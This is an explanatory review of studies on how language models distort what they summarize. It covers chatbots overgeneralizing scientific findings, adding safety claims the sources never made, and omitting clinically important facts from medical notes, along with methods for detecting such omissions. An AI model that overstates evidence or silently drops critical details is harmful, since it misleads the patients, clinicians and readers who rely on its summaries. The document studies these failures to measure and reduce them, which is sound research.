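Peters and Chin-Yee's most quoted result is that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases. DeepSeek with the simple prompt had the lowest rate, and LLaMA 3.3 with the accuracy prompt had the highest. If anything, these rates understate the problem for those models, because 20 of the 100 medical abstracts were already generalized and a summary couldn't broaden them further. With the accuracy prompt, LLaMA 3.3 broadened 73 of the remaining 80 (91%).

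The other 100 abstracts are much less informative because 88 of them were already generalized, so even a model that broadened everything could have added only 12 points.

Some of the changes would matter to a doctor. One abstract concluded that weekly dulaglutide at either of two doses controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but had no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3's version described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients. It omits the doses, the duration and the lack of effect on body mass index, and adds a claim about safety that the original conclusion didn't make.

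Peters and Chin-Yee report that six of the ten models generalized significantly more often than the abstracts did. ChatGPT-4.5 is one of the six and Claude 3.7 Sonnet is not, although their net figures are close, at 21 and 20. Their p-values (how often chance alone would produce a gap at least this large) were 0.047 and 0.064. Neither meets the stricter cutoff of 0.025 that the researchers set to allow for multiple tests. The researchers' advice to use Claude for summarizing research therefore has better support from the results for Claude 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet than from those for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

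### Models against human summarizers

For the 100 full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, which medical experts write for other experts. The odds of overgeneralizing the article's findings were 4.85 times as high for the models' summaries as for the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

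The odds of a feature are the share of texts that have it divided by the share that don't, so a share of 80% means odds of 4. If *p* is the share of the models' summaries with a generalized conclusion and *q* is the share of the human ones, then

odds ratio = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] ÷ [*q* ÷ (1 − *q*)].

Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, a press release about the study, describes chatbots as "nearly five times as likely" to produce broad generalizations. That is roughly right only if such generalizations are rare. The same odds ratio is compatible with very different rates:

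| Generalized human summaries | Generalized model summaries at an odds ratio of 4.85 | Times as common |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 4.1 |
| 20% | 55% | 2.7 |
| 50% | 83% | 1.7 |
| 80% | 95% | 1.2 |

An odds ratio shows which group has more of something and how firmly the data support a difference, but readers also need a rate to know how many summaries are affected. Peters and Chin-Yee write that LLaMA 3.3's summaries were 39 times more likely than the abstracts to contain generalized conclusions, but this figure is an odds ratio from a statistical model. With the simple prompt, 89% of LLaMA 3.3's summaries of medical abstracts were generalized, compared with 20% of the abstracts, which is about 4.5 times as many.

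The pooled figure of 4.85 also covers models with very different results. Compared with the human summaries, the odds ratio was about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. The comparison included no Claude models, the family whose summaries had stayed closest to the abstracts. The human summaries did not differ significantly from the articles.

### Temperature and prompts

Temperature controls how much chance affects a model's choice of each token. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7. If half the summaries at 0.7 were generalized, about 19% of those at 0 would be. Peters and Chin-Yee therefore recommend a low temperature, though they collected only 400 summaries at temperature 0.

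Greedy decoding, equivalent to a temperature of 0, had the opposite effect on certainty in Belem and colleagues' tests of newer models. Low temperatures may help with scope but hurt with certainty, or newer models may respond differently. Until someone measures scope and certainty on the same models, a low temperature is a weak safeguard.

A prompt asking for accuracy raised the odds of a generalized conclusion by a factor of 1.90 (95% interval 1.11 to 3.26), while the step-by-step prompt made no significant difference. Across the six models that received every prompt, the average share of generalized medical summaries rose from 53% with the simple prompt to 64% with the accuracy prompt. DeepSeek accounts for more than half of that increase, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet generalized less often with the accuracy prompt.

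Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the prompt may have backfired, much as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one. A simpler explanation is that models write longer summaries when asked for accuracy. A summary counts as generalized if it contains even one present-tense claim, and a longer summary has more chances to contain one. Comparing the lengths of the summaries would test this.

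A general instruction to be accurate doesn't specify that tense or scope matters. Belem and colleagues had some success when they named the property they wanted, the degree of certainty. A prompt that asks a model to keep the study's population, duration and tense might therefore do better.

### Newer models and attempts to repeat the result

Peters and Chin-Yee also concluded that newer models tended to be worse, but their results show a consistent trend only within the LLaMA and Claude families. The clearest evidence is LLaMA's net figure, which rose from 31 to 69 between two versions tested at the same size, through the same kind of interface and at the same temperature. Claude's rose from −1 to 11 and then 20. OpenAI's rose from 30 for GPT-4 Turbo to 45 for ChatGPT-4o, then fell to 21 for ChatGPT-4.5. DeepSeek with the simple prompt also did slightly better than the older GPT-4 Turbo.

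Their main explanation is preference training, which may reward widely applicable answers as well as confident ones. They note that ChatGPT-4.5 was still a research preview, which would fit this explanation if the later stages of tuning cause the problem, but a single model is weak evidence for that.

No one seems to have fully repeated the study on models from 2026. The closest attempt is in a footnote to Grawitch's *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, an essay critical of the study. Grawitch gave Peters and Chin-Yee's own article to ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the study's three prompts, and the same kinds of generalization "did not reliably appear". Grawitch calls this anecdotal, and one article can't show much about how often models overgeneralize.

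*CalBrief* (2026), a pilot benchmark with 96 takeaways from 16 sets of papers, tests whether models describe the strength and scope of evidence correctly. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash were too conservative, mostly because of the set of labels they had to choose from. This result doesn't contradict Peters and Chin-Yee, since a model can rate evidence cautiously when asked to label it and still write "D lowers blood pressure" in a summary.

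### What the headline rates count

Peters and Chin-Yee break down the four older models' broadened summaries by type. Oddly, the total number of overgeneralizations in every condition equals the number of shifts from past to present tense. With the simple prompt, for example, GPT-4 Turbo overgeneralized 41 of 200 abstracts and shifted the tense in 41, but it replaced a non-generic claim with a generic one in 51.

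The definitions explain this, because generics and recommendations such as "doctors should consider D" are both in the present tense. A text therefore counts as generalized exactly when it contains a present-tense claim about results. The researchers give no breakdown for the newer models, but they applied the same rule to them, so the figures of 26% to 73% are in effect rates of tense shifts.

That makes the rate too low in one respect. If an abstract already contains a present-tense claim about results, no change a summary makes to its scope can add to the total. At least ten of GPT-4 Turbo's 51 new generics were not counted for this reason. A summary could also reduce the trial to "D lowered blood pressure", without mentioning who took part, and still count as restricted.

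Recommendations hardly affect the total. With the simple prompt, the four older models turned descriptions into recommendations in 19 summaries and recommendations into descriptions in 30. Dropping a recommendation may be an omission if the reader needed the advice.

### When the present tense changes the claim

The rate is also too high in another respect, because some tense shifts are only a matter of style. What matters is whether anything else in the sentence still ties the result to the study:

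| Output | What ties it to the trial | What the present tense does |
|---|---|---|
| "In this 12-week trial, systolic pressure falls 4 mmHg more on D than on placebo." | The mention of the trial | Nothing, since it still reports one result |
| "Eleven of the 42 patients on D stop because of dizziness." | The exact count | Nothing, since the count can only describe these patients |
| "The study concludes that D lowers blood pressure." | The attribution | Presents a general claim as the authors' own |
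| "D lowers blood pressure." | Nothing | Turns the result into a standing fact |

Utrecht University illustrates the problem with "The treatment was effective in this study" becoming "The treatment is effective". This changes the tense and deletes "in this study", and the deletion is probably more misleading. "The treatment is effective in this study" is awkward, but it would mislead few readers.

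Peters and Chin-Yee's randomly selected examples include one summary that shifts the tense and another that turns an association into a cause, and their coding treats the two alike. In the first, the abstract reported that bariatric surgery "was associated" with fewer obesity-related cancers in adults with obesity. DeepSeek wrote that it "is associated" with them, naming the same group and the same comparison. In the second, the abstract reported that, among women who had had diabetes in pregnancy, each additional healthy factor was associated with a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. ChatGPT-4o made this a causal claim by writing that each healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk".

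Tense matters most when the facts can change. The press release's title states in the present tense that most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings. The past-tense version is still true, because it describes ten particular models. The present-tense version became doubtful as soon as developers released new models, and it could mislead someone choosing a chatbot today. Findings about prices, infection rates or hospital waiting times can also go out of date, while a finding about how a kidney filters blood will probably hold.

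Annotators in a study by Chen and colleagues thought that 58% of deliberate tense shifts made a claim stronger. If the same share applied to ChatGPT-4o's 48 broadened medical summaries, about 28 would be real overstatements and the rest would be differences in style. This is a rough estimate, and the true number of overstatements could easily be higher, because real summaries often drop other details as well as changing the tense.

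### How readers take generics and past-tense claims

A tense shift or a generic distorts a finding only if it changes what readers conclude. Peters and colleagues tested this with the 18 conclusions described earlier, which laypeople, experts and two language models rated on five-point scales. Overall, participants rated generics as applying more widely than past-tense versions (by 0.36 points) and hedged versions (by 0.30). They also found the past-tense versions slightly more credible than the generics.

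Who was reading made a similar difference. The table shows how each group's ratings of generics compared with those of laypeople:

| Group | How widely the claim applies | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists (136) | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| Biomedical researchers (65) | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| ChatGPT-5 (50 runs) | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (50 runs) | +0.53 | +0.69 |

Experts from other fields did not differ significantly from laypeople. This suggests caution comes from knowing the field rather than from having an advanced degree, but the sample included only 39 of these experts.

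When the wording changed to the past tense, psychologists lowered their ratings of scope by 0.49 points more than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers by 0.24 points more. The two models lowered theirs even less than laypeople, if at all. Peters and colleagues conclude that past-tense wording may not reliably stop lay readers from overgeneralizing.

An experiment with news headlines also supports this. Clelland and Haigh (2025), in *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research*, showed 101 adults 18 real headlines of the form "exercise helps teens quit smoking". Some participants saw the original present-tense wording, others saw "helped" and others saw "helps some teens". Participants estimated what percentage of the group in the headline would benefit. The average estimate was 54.2% for the original wording, 55.0% for the past tense and 50.0% with "some". The past tense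 made no detectable difference, and even adding "some" lowered the estimate by only about four points.

These results weaken Peters and Chin-Yee's recommendation that developers make models report findings in the past tense. Given how they define a generalized conclusion, using the past tense would push their measure towards zero, but many lay readers would draw much the same conclusions as before. Readers seem to need the limits spelled out, as in "D lowered blood pressure slightly in 84 people aged 65 to 80".

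Peters and colleagues also asked people and models which of four wordings would best report a significant, medium-sized effect. Among the people who chose one, 64% preferred "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", and only 6% chose the bare generic, "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic in 26 of 50 runs, and the justification in one run was that hedging can "dilute the message". DeepSeek-V3.1 chose it in only 2 of 50. These results give some reason to doubt that the problem ended with the models of early 2025, although choosing a wording in a survey isn't the same as writing a summary.

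### Is the source too strict a yardstick?

Grawitch mainly objects that Peters and Chin-Yee hold summaries to the wrong standard. Abstracts are short and cautious by design, and authors use the discussion section to explain what their results might mean beyond the sample. Readers expect a summary to include some of this explanation too. On this view, "D lowers blood pressure in older adults" may be a reasonable inference from the trial, and counting every broader wording as an error fails to distinguish inference from exaggeration.

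The study's design addresses part of this. In the tests with abstracts, the models received only the abstract, so they had no discussion section to draw on. In the tests with full articles, they had one, and Peters and Chin-Yee compared the summaries with both the articles and the human versions. The models' summaries were still far more likely to contain generalized conclusions (odds ratio 6.72). The human experts interpreted the same articles for busy doctors without a significant increase in such conclusions.

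Abstracts are not always so cautious. In most of the journals that Thelwall studied, the abstract was bolder than the discussion, and 88 of Peters and Chin-Yee's 100 abstracts from the nonmedical journals were already generalized. The cautious abstracts are mostly medical. This supports Grawitch in one way, since the past tense is common in top medical journals and a model that doesn't use it may be breaking a convention instead of inflating a claim.

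In *Generalization bias in science*, Peters, Krauss and Braganza argue that researchers extend findings beyond their samples automatically, and often without enough evidence. They base this on earlier findings from across the cognitive sciences, so it is an interpretation rather than a direct measurement, but it undermines the idea that broadening a claim is harmless because scientists routinely do it.

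A summary can also attribute its own inference to the study. In one of Peters and Chin-Yee's examples, researchers reported in an abstract that a procedure on leg veins "was safe and could be performed successfully" in patients with no other surgical options. DeepSeek's summary began "The study concluded that" and called the procedure safe and effective. Even if a specialist would agree, the researchers' conclusion was narrower. A summary that added "this suggests the procedure may work more widely" as its own comment would let readers distinguish the study's conclusion from the summary's inference.

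What survives of the objection is that the coding puts trivial and serious changes in the same category. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) offers a way to separate them, by scoring a claim from 1 to 5 according to how much repair it would need. Claims about drug D might score as follows:

| Output | Repair | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "In a 12-week trial of older adults with mild hypertension, D lowers systolic pressure slightly more than placebo." | None | 1 |
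| "D slightly lowers blood pressure in older adults with mild hypertension." | Append the length of the trial | 2 |
| "D lowers blood pressure." | Revise to say in whom, and by how little | 3 |
| "D is a safe and effective treatment for high blood pressure." | Recast to include the patients who stopped because of dizziness | 4 |

A claim scores 5 if no added qualification could make it accurate. All four of these sentences would count as generalized under Peters and Chin-Yee's coding. The finer scale is closer to what a patient cares about, but graders have to decide how much each missing detail matters, so they will probably agree less often than graders who only check the tense of a verb.

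## Omission

An editor can fix "D lowers the risk of stroke" by adding one word, but a summary that never mentions dizziness has no faulty sentence to fix. To find the omission, a checker has to start from the source and judge separately whether the information belonged in the output and whether it is missing. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) call a source sentence *salient* if it belongs in the summary and *covered* if the summary contains its content. A harmful omission is source information that is salient but not covered.

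### What belongs in the output

In the drug D trial, 11 of 42 patients on D withdrew because of dizziness, compared with 2 of 42 on placebo, which is about one extra withdrawal for every five patients who took D. That could decide whether a 78-year-old who lives alone and has already had a fall takes the drug. A statistician pooling blood pressure results from twenty trials can ignore the withdrawals but needs the size of each group, which the 78-year-old doesn't need. The same omission can therefore be harmful for one reader and harmless for another, and an evaluator who doesn't know what the summary is for can't tell whether it is harmful.

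One way to deal with this is to measure omissions against a specific purpose. In *MED-OMIT*, Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues extract facts from a conversation between a patient and a clinician and find those missing from a summary of the patient's history. They weight each missing fact by its importance to a simulated differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms. These weights suit diagnosis but might not suit another task. For example, a penicillin allergy rarely explains a cough, so it would probably get little weight, but it matters a great deal to whoever writes the prescription.

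Even for a single purpose, graders need guidance on which details matter. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, two frontier models graded the importance of the same clinical details and agreed barely more than chance would predict (kappa 0.18). Kappa rose to 0.66 with a written rubric, but that test also used a different pair of models and a larger set of details. The rubric calls a fact critical if losing it could plausibly change a clinical decision or affect safety, supporting if the loss only makes the record worse, and peripheral if the loss has no plausible consequence.

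The second judgment is harder than it looks because a text can state the same fact more than once. Of 1,791 facts in the clinical notes behind that study, 32% appeared in more than one place. A note might leave an allergy out of the allergy list but mention it in the patient's history. A pharmacist who checks only the list would then miss an allergy that someone reading the whole note would find.

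### Omissions in clinical summaries

Clinicians who check AI-written summaries usually find more omissions than fabrications. Lin and colleagues cite two such reviews. Kahl and colleagues (2026) studied summaries from a tool built into Epic, a widely used medical records system, and Williams and colleagues (2025) studied GPT-4's summaries of emergency department visits. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites a third review, by Asgari and colleagues (2025), in which 50 doctors annotated language models' notes sentence by sentence. Fox and colleagues' own large review had different results.

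| Review | Texts | Omissions | Fabrications or additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahl and colleagues | 147 chart summaries | 46 | 5 |
| Williams and colleagues | Emergency department summaries | In 47% of summaries | In 42% of summaries |
| Asgari and colleagues | Notes with 12,999 sentences | 3.45% of transcript sentences | 1.47% of note sentences |
| Fox and colleagues | 565 notes | 143 of 618 errors (23%) | 181 of 618 errors (29%) |

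The two percentages from Asgari and colleagues have different denominators. A transcript normally has more sentences than the note a system writes from it, so the error counts probably differ by more than the percentages do.

Fox and colleagues tested three commercial scribes, products that draft clinical notes from consultations. All three wrote notes on the same 142 consultations, none of which involved real patients. Claude Opus 5 searched every note twelve times. Eleven of the searches each looked for a particular kind of error, and the other looked for anything else. Of the errors it proposed, 5,898 passed a filter for importance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 tried to refute each of these, with a third model settling disagreements, and 618 remained. Many of the 618 are duplicates, because the researchers didn't merge the results of different searches.

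The omissions were serious. In one consultation, the doctor asked about allergies and the patient answered, but the note recorded a prescription and no allergy status. One product left out the diagnosis in 22 consultations. In one of these, the doctor told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, and the note included the advice but not the reason for it. The diagnosis was missing from notes in both of the product's templates, which points to the format of its notes as the cause.

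An omission share of 23% is far below the 54% to 86% in the human audits that Fox and colleagues cite. They argue that differences of this size can come from the reviewers' standards alone. To test the effect of the standard, they took 1,295 of the proposed errors and told Claude Opus 5 to keep whatever a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, instead of refuting whatever it could. The share it kept rose from 9.3% to 79.0%.

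That explains why audits disagree about the number of errors, but it does less to explain the mix of error types. Omissions made up 22% of the errors that Claude Opus 5 kept under the strict instruction and 28% under the lenient one, and 34% of those that GPT-5.5 kept under the strict one. These shares are all well below 54%. The search stage may matter more, since only one of the eleven targeted searches looked for omissions, and it supplied 22% of the candidates. The refuting models also rejected some omissions because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note, the reason for 10 of the 40 rejections that the researchers sampled.

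The estimate that about one note in six contains an omission is better supported than any claim about what share of all errors are omissions, because the studies agree more closely on it. Fox and colleagues found omissions in 15.4% of notes. In a study they cite by Taylor and colleagues (2026), physicians reviewed 356 AI drafts of their own notes and reported accidental omissions in 18%.

### Misleading news previews

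A headline is a very short summary, and often the only part of a story that people see. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What's Left Unsaid?*, cite a finding that social media users share more than 75% of links without clicking on them. They collected 6,000 real news previews, each made up of a headline and a picture. Journalists wrote these headlines, but an AI system that condenses news into one-line alerts must also choose what to leave out. One preview presents an operation as a coordinated crackdown on illegal actors, while the article highlights public concern that aggressive operations were affecting ordinary immigrants.

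Li and colleagues used two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, to label the previews. Each model described what a reader would conclude from the preview alone, then from the full article, and labeled the preview misleading if the two conclusions differed substantially. The researchers kept only previews to which both models gave the same label, so the collection contains fewer borderline cases than a real news feed. They also balanced it so that half the previews were misleading, which means it can't show how common misleading previews are. Missing background or conditions accounted for 67% of the misleading previews in the test set.

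Smaller models missed most of these omissions even when given the full article. Qwen3-VL-8B caught only 42% of the misleading previews, though it correctly passed 95% of the others. A version that reasons before answering caught 71% but passed only 68%. Li and colleagues then trained Qwen3-VL-8B to explain how the two readings differ before giving a verdict, and the trained model caught 88% and passed 84%.

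Models also had to repair the headlines with at most three extra words. Qwen3-VL-8B fixed 88% of them when it received a good explanation of what was missing, but 27% when it had to find the problem itself. In another test, which replaced the explanation with a statement that the headline was misleading, the success rate was only 17%. A detector that names the missing fact is therefore much more useful to an editor than one that gives a score.

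### Asking whether the output entails the source

Since ordinary hallucination detectors check only what the output says, the simplest remedy is to swap the two texts and ask whether the output entails each fact in the source. If *f*₁ to *f*ₘ are the source facts and *w*ᵢ is the importance of *f*ᵢ, then

coverage = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ *E*(*O*, *f*ᵢ) ÷ Σᵢ *w*ᵢ,

where *E*(*O*, *f*ᵢ) is the probability that the output entails *f*ᵢ. For a summary of the drug D passage that leaves out the last sentence, the fact "eleven patients on D stopped because of dizziness" gets a probability near zero, so coverage falls.

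The swap also makes entailment too strict a test. A summary might say that dizziness made more patients stop taking D than placebo, which tells a reader most of what matters but doesn't entail that eleven patients stopped. Lin and colleagues therefore label each source sentence as absent, indirectly reflected or directly stated. A sentence is indirectly reflected if it supports something in the summary but adds a value, a time or a method that the summary doesn't give. They treat such a sentence as covered. The drawback is that "a few patients on D felt dizzy" might also count as covering the eleven withdrawals.

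Dejl and colleagues, who measure coverage against a fixed set of texts, compared three ways of doing it. The score, which they call comprehensiveness, is recall in each case, but the methods find the covered and missing facts differently:

- The entailment method splits the texts and the answer into atomic claims, discards claims that are irrelevant to the user's question, and tests pairs of the remaining claims for entailment. A fact counts as covered if some claim in the answer entails it, directly or through a chain of other claims.
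- The question method generates questions such as "Why did patients stop taking D?", answers them once from the texts and once from the answer under evaluation, and compares the results.
- The direct method gives a language model everything at once and asks it to list the covered and missing facts.

The entailment method also finds the shortest list of facts that would make the answer complete. If an answer lacks both "eleven patients on D stopped because of dizziness" and "some patients on D felt dizzy", only the first needs to be added, because it entails the second. But the method takes a lot of computation. With *a* claims in the answer and *b* facts in the texts, it makes 2*ab* + *b*(*b* − 1) comparisons, which is 47,800 for 20 claims and 200 facts.

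Entailment was also the least accurate method. Dejl and colleagues checked the best version of each method by hand on 50 examples and found the lists of facts fully correct in 48% of cases for entailment, 66% for questions and 88% for the direct method. They think entailment did worse because it compares claims without their context. The direct method's performance depended more on which of five open-weight models ran it. With gpt-oss-120b, it sometimes failed to match reworded facts when the texts were long.

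These examples were fairly easy. They came from sets of short texts that contradict one another, and an incomplete answer typically left out one side entirely. A missing caveat in an otherwise thorough summary is much harder to notice.

### Learning what clinicians include

A hospital record is too long to check every sentence cheaply, and most of it doesn't belong in a summary. Lin and colleagues built OmitEHR to learn what does belong from summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were in wide use. It works as follows:

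1. For 5,000 past hospital stays, GPT-5-mini labeled each sentence in the record as absent from, indirectly reflected in or directly stated in the clinician's summary. There were 2.9 million sentences, and about 36% fell into the last two groups.
2. A small model learned to predict from the record alone whether a sentence would fall into one of those two groups. Its prediction serves as the measure of salience.
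3. For a new stay, this model ranks every sentence in the record and keeps the top 100.
4. A language model checks whether the AI-written summary covers each of the 100, and OmitEHR reports those it does not cover.

The number of language model calls does not depend on the length of the record. A check took under 20 seconds and cost $0.03 to $0.13, about a sixth as much as having a language model judge the importance of every sentence.

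Lin and colleagues tested OmitEHR on 25 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each summary, two clinicians reviewed OmitEHR's ten highest-ranked candidate omissions and ten from a pipeline in which GPT-5-mini judged importance. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.6 of OmitEHR's candidates per summary, compared with 3.3 of the other pipeline's. Both clinicians confirmed 2.8 of OmitEHR's, compared with 0.7 of the other pipeline's. The clinicians agreed on only 71 of the 141 OmitEHR candidates that at least one of them considered a real omission, so even doctors with the full record often disagree about what a summary needed.

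The review included no decoys, so it can't show how readily the clinicians would have confirmed a harmless gap. It also measured how many of the reported omissions were real but not how many omissions OmitEHR missed, which could be a large number. The test records averaged about 595 sentences, of which 37%, or roughly 220, were labeled salient. Even a perfect ranking couldn't fit all of these into a list of 100, although many probably repeat one another. The actual top 100 contained 52% of the salient sentences in an average record.

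Past summaries are also imperfect examples to learn from. An audit in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with transcripts of the consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. In the larger collection, missing facts made up 56% of all discrepancies. Occasional lapses should largely cancel out over 5,000 hospital stays, but if doctors at a hospital routinely leave out how a patient will get home, OmitEHR will learn to treat that information as unimportant.

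### Embeddings and likelihoods

Other methods detect omissions without using a language model as a judge. EmbedKDECheck, which Oukelmoun and colleagues introduced in 2025 for medical summaries, uses embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. Kernel density estimation puts a smooth bump at the position of each piece of the summary and adds the bumps up. If the total is low at the position of a part of the source, the summary has nothing similar to that part, so the method flags it as a possible omission. The method takes little compute, but as Lin and colleagues point out, it ignores clinical importance.

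A similarity-based check may also count a source sentence as covered when the summary only shares its topic. "Two patients on placebo stopped because of dizziness" is probably close to "Eleven patients on D stopped because of dizziness", so a summary with only the placebo count could appear to cover both.

*COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) tests whether a summary depends on a fact by changing that fact in the source. Suppose someone replaces "dizziness" in the drug D passage with "headaches". A summary that mentions dizziness now fits the source badly, and a language model will consider it a less likely summary. A summary that never mentioned dizziness fits about as well as before. For a summary *O* with *T* tokens, the method measures the average log-probability that a model gives each token, given the source *S* and the tokens before it:

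ℓ(*O* | *S*) = (1/*T*) Σₜ log *p*(*o*ₜ | *S*, *o*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁).

It then repeats the calculation with the altered source *S*′ and takes the difference:

Δ = ℓ(*O* | *S*) − ℓ(*O* | *S*′).

For example, if the average is −1.20 with the original passage and −1.32 with the altered one, Δ is 0.12. For a summary that leaves out the dizziness, the averages might be −1.10 and −1.11, so Δ is only 0.01. The omission score is −Δ, averaged over up to three different replacements, so a higher score means the fact is more likely to be missing.

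The researchers tested this on 80 pairs of meeting summaries. One summary in each pair contained a chosen fact, and the other was the same except that it omitted the fact or stated it more vaguely, for instance as "a large share" of schools instead of "nearly three quarters". Falcon-7B, Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B calculated the probabilities, and the table gives the range of AUROC across the four models.

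| Change to the source | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Replace the fact, averaged over up to three replacements | 0.764 to 0.825 |
| Replace the fact once | 0.713 to 0.779 |
| Delete the fact | 0.731 to 0.787 |
| Delete an unrelated passage | 0.493 to 0.527 |
| Replace the fact once, minus the effect of rewording it (76 pairs) | 0.591 to 0.624 |

The best method that compared only the texts was an entailment model that checked whether the summary entailed the fact. It scored 0.640. An English version of EmbedKDECheck scored 0.501, which is no better than guessing. Most of the summary's content was unchanged in these pairs, so the test was poorly suited to a method that looks for uncovered regions.

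Deleting an unrelated passage had almost no effect, so the score responds to the chosen fact. But the last row shows that it also responds to wording. Replacing the fact with a paraphrase often changed the probability of the summary too, because a summary that copies a phrase from the source becomes less likely when the phrase disappears. Subtracting this effect lowered AUROC to about 0.6. For one pair of summaries, changing "simple" to "complex" in the source affected the summary containing the fact more, as it should, but changing "simple" to "straightforward" affected the other summary more.

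The weakness matters because good summaries often paraphrase. Someone also has to choose which fact to test, so the method can only check whether that fact is present, not whether it should have been included.

### Can language models notice what is absent?

Models are surprisingly bad at answering "is anything important missing?", though asking them seems the obvious way to check for omissions. *AbsenceBench* (2025) gave language models an original document and an edited copy. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports that the models found inserted text with F1 scores between 86.2% and 99.5%, depending on the kind of document, but that their scores dropped by an average of 56.9% when the edit removed text.

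*AbsenceBench* attributes models' difficulty in detecting omissions to attention, the mechanism through which a model relates each token to others, because a gap has no tokens to attend to. Adding placeholders where text had been removed restored much of the lost performance. An evaluator can't do this with a summary, because they would need to have found the omission already to know where to put the placeholder.

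*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* studied the same question in clinical notes, where the judge has a transcript and a note in different words. The study removed, added or altered one fact in each of a set of verified notes. It then measured how often the judge, a GPT model without extended reasoning, scored the flawed note lower than the intact one. Ties counted as half, so guessing gives 0.5.

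| Method | Added or altered fact | Removed fact |
|---|---|---|
| Asked once whether the transcript supports the note (yes or no) | 0.875 | 0.500 |
| Scored support and completeness, eight times | 0.939 | 0.634 |
| Checked a list of facts from the transcript against the note | 0.661 | 0.795 |

Changing the judge's prompt barely helped. The paper's own production judge, whose prompt excludes omissions, scored 0.518 on removed facts with the exclusion, 0.505 without it, and only 0.556 with an explicit instruction to report omissions.

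Turning the search for something absent into a series of lookups did help. A model first lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note, and a judge then decides for each fact whether the note contains it. The separate decisions matter more than the list. On a smaller set of notes, giving the list to an ordinary judge that still returned a single score raised its result from 0.570 to 0.634, while deciding fact by fact reached 0.786. This weakens the idea that attention alone explains the failure, since the same kind of model does much better when it has something to look for.

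One objection is that the researchers built their test notes by listing facts from transcripts, which gives an advantage to a detector that does the same. In their tests, though, a simpler list-based method with separately written prompts did about as well. A physician also reviewed ten notes where the list method and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which verdict came from which, and agreed with the list method on all ten. However, the physician was one of the paper's authors.

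The table compares two versions of a note, but in practice a detector has only one. Averaging the decisions hides an omission, because one missing fact among about 38 hardly changes the average. Average coverage was 95.3% for intact notes and 92.9% for notes with an omission. A better rule, which flags a note if any fact graded critical is missing, caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the intact ones. A single prompt that told the model to list the facts and check them, and allowed it more reasoning, caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%.

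Both methods still miss most omissions. When the note stated the removed fact somewhere else, the first method caught none of the omissions and the second caught 7%. Some of those misses may be reasonable, since the information is still in the note.

People don't seem to share the detectors' blind spot for omissions. In a study by Biro and colleagues (2025), physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors, with similar rates for omissions and factual errors. The task was different, so the comparison is only suggestive, and the physicians still missed most of the errors.

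These results seem to conflict with the direct method's success in the tests by Dejl and colleagues. But their prompt asked the model to list the covered and missing facts, the step that helped most with clinical notes. Their test texts were also shorter, and the omissions were larger.

### Penalizing every missing detail

A detector that flags every absence is no more useful than one that ignores them all. The simpler list-based method for clinical notes checked about 62 facts per consultation, regardless of importance, and flagged 98.7% of the intact notes. If the rule based on critical facts also covers supporting ones, it catches 59.0% of the notes with an omission but wrongly flags 35.7% of the intact ones, because good notes routinely leave out supporting facts.

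A model can also learn this error from its training data. Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, wanted an embedding model that responds to facts instead of wording. In 99.58% of cases, the original model, F2LLM-v2-80M, rated a near-copy with one false detail closer to the original text than a faithful rewrite was. Adeola retrained it on about 66,600 sets of three texts: an original, a long rewrite that kept every fact, and a near-copy with one fact changed. The retrained model rated the faithful rewrite closer in 29% of cases, up from 0.4%.

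But every good rewrite in the training data was complete, so the model also learned to treat missing information as a sign that two texts differ. Adeola calls this the *omission penalty*. If *F*(*S*) is the set of facts in the source and *F*(*O*) the set in the output, an ordinary faithful summary satisfies

*F*(*O*) ⊆ *F*(*S*),

while the training rewarded

*F*(*O*) = *F*(*S*).

A useful summary can't meet the second condition. On 1,600 summaries of news articles, retraining lowered the correlation between the similarity score and experts' ratings of factual consistency from 0.206 to 0.020. Experts gave full marks to one summary about Chelsea's interest in the footballer Yoshinori Muto, but retraining lowered its similarity to the article from 0.91 to 0.45. An equally faithful summary about Leicester City also left out background, yet its score rose from 0.54 to 0.94.

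Developers who want to discourage omissions therefore need training examples of acceptable ones. For a patient reading about drug D, such an example could leave out that the two groups were the same size but mention the dizziness. A matching bad example would do the reverse, so a model couldn't tell the examples apart just by counting missing facts.

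## True statements in a misleading arrangement

A summary made only of sentences copied from its source can't contain an invented fact, and each sentence keeps its hedges and tense, but the summary can still mislead. *Extractive is not Faithful* (Zhang, Wan and Bansal, 2022) gives the example of a news article about litter on Mount Everest. The article says that most climbers never reach the summit, but that they leave thousands of pounds of trash. It then says "that's why" a group from the Indian army plans to climb the mountain and collect waste. One program copied the sentence about climbers failing and the sentence about the army but left out the part about trash between them, so "that's why" in its summary refers to the failed climbs.

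### Summaries made of copied sentences

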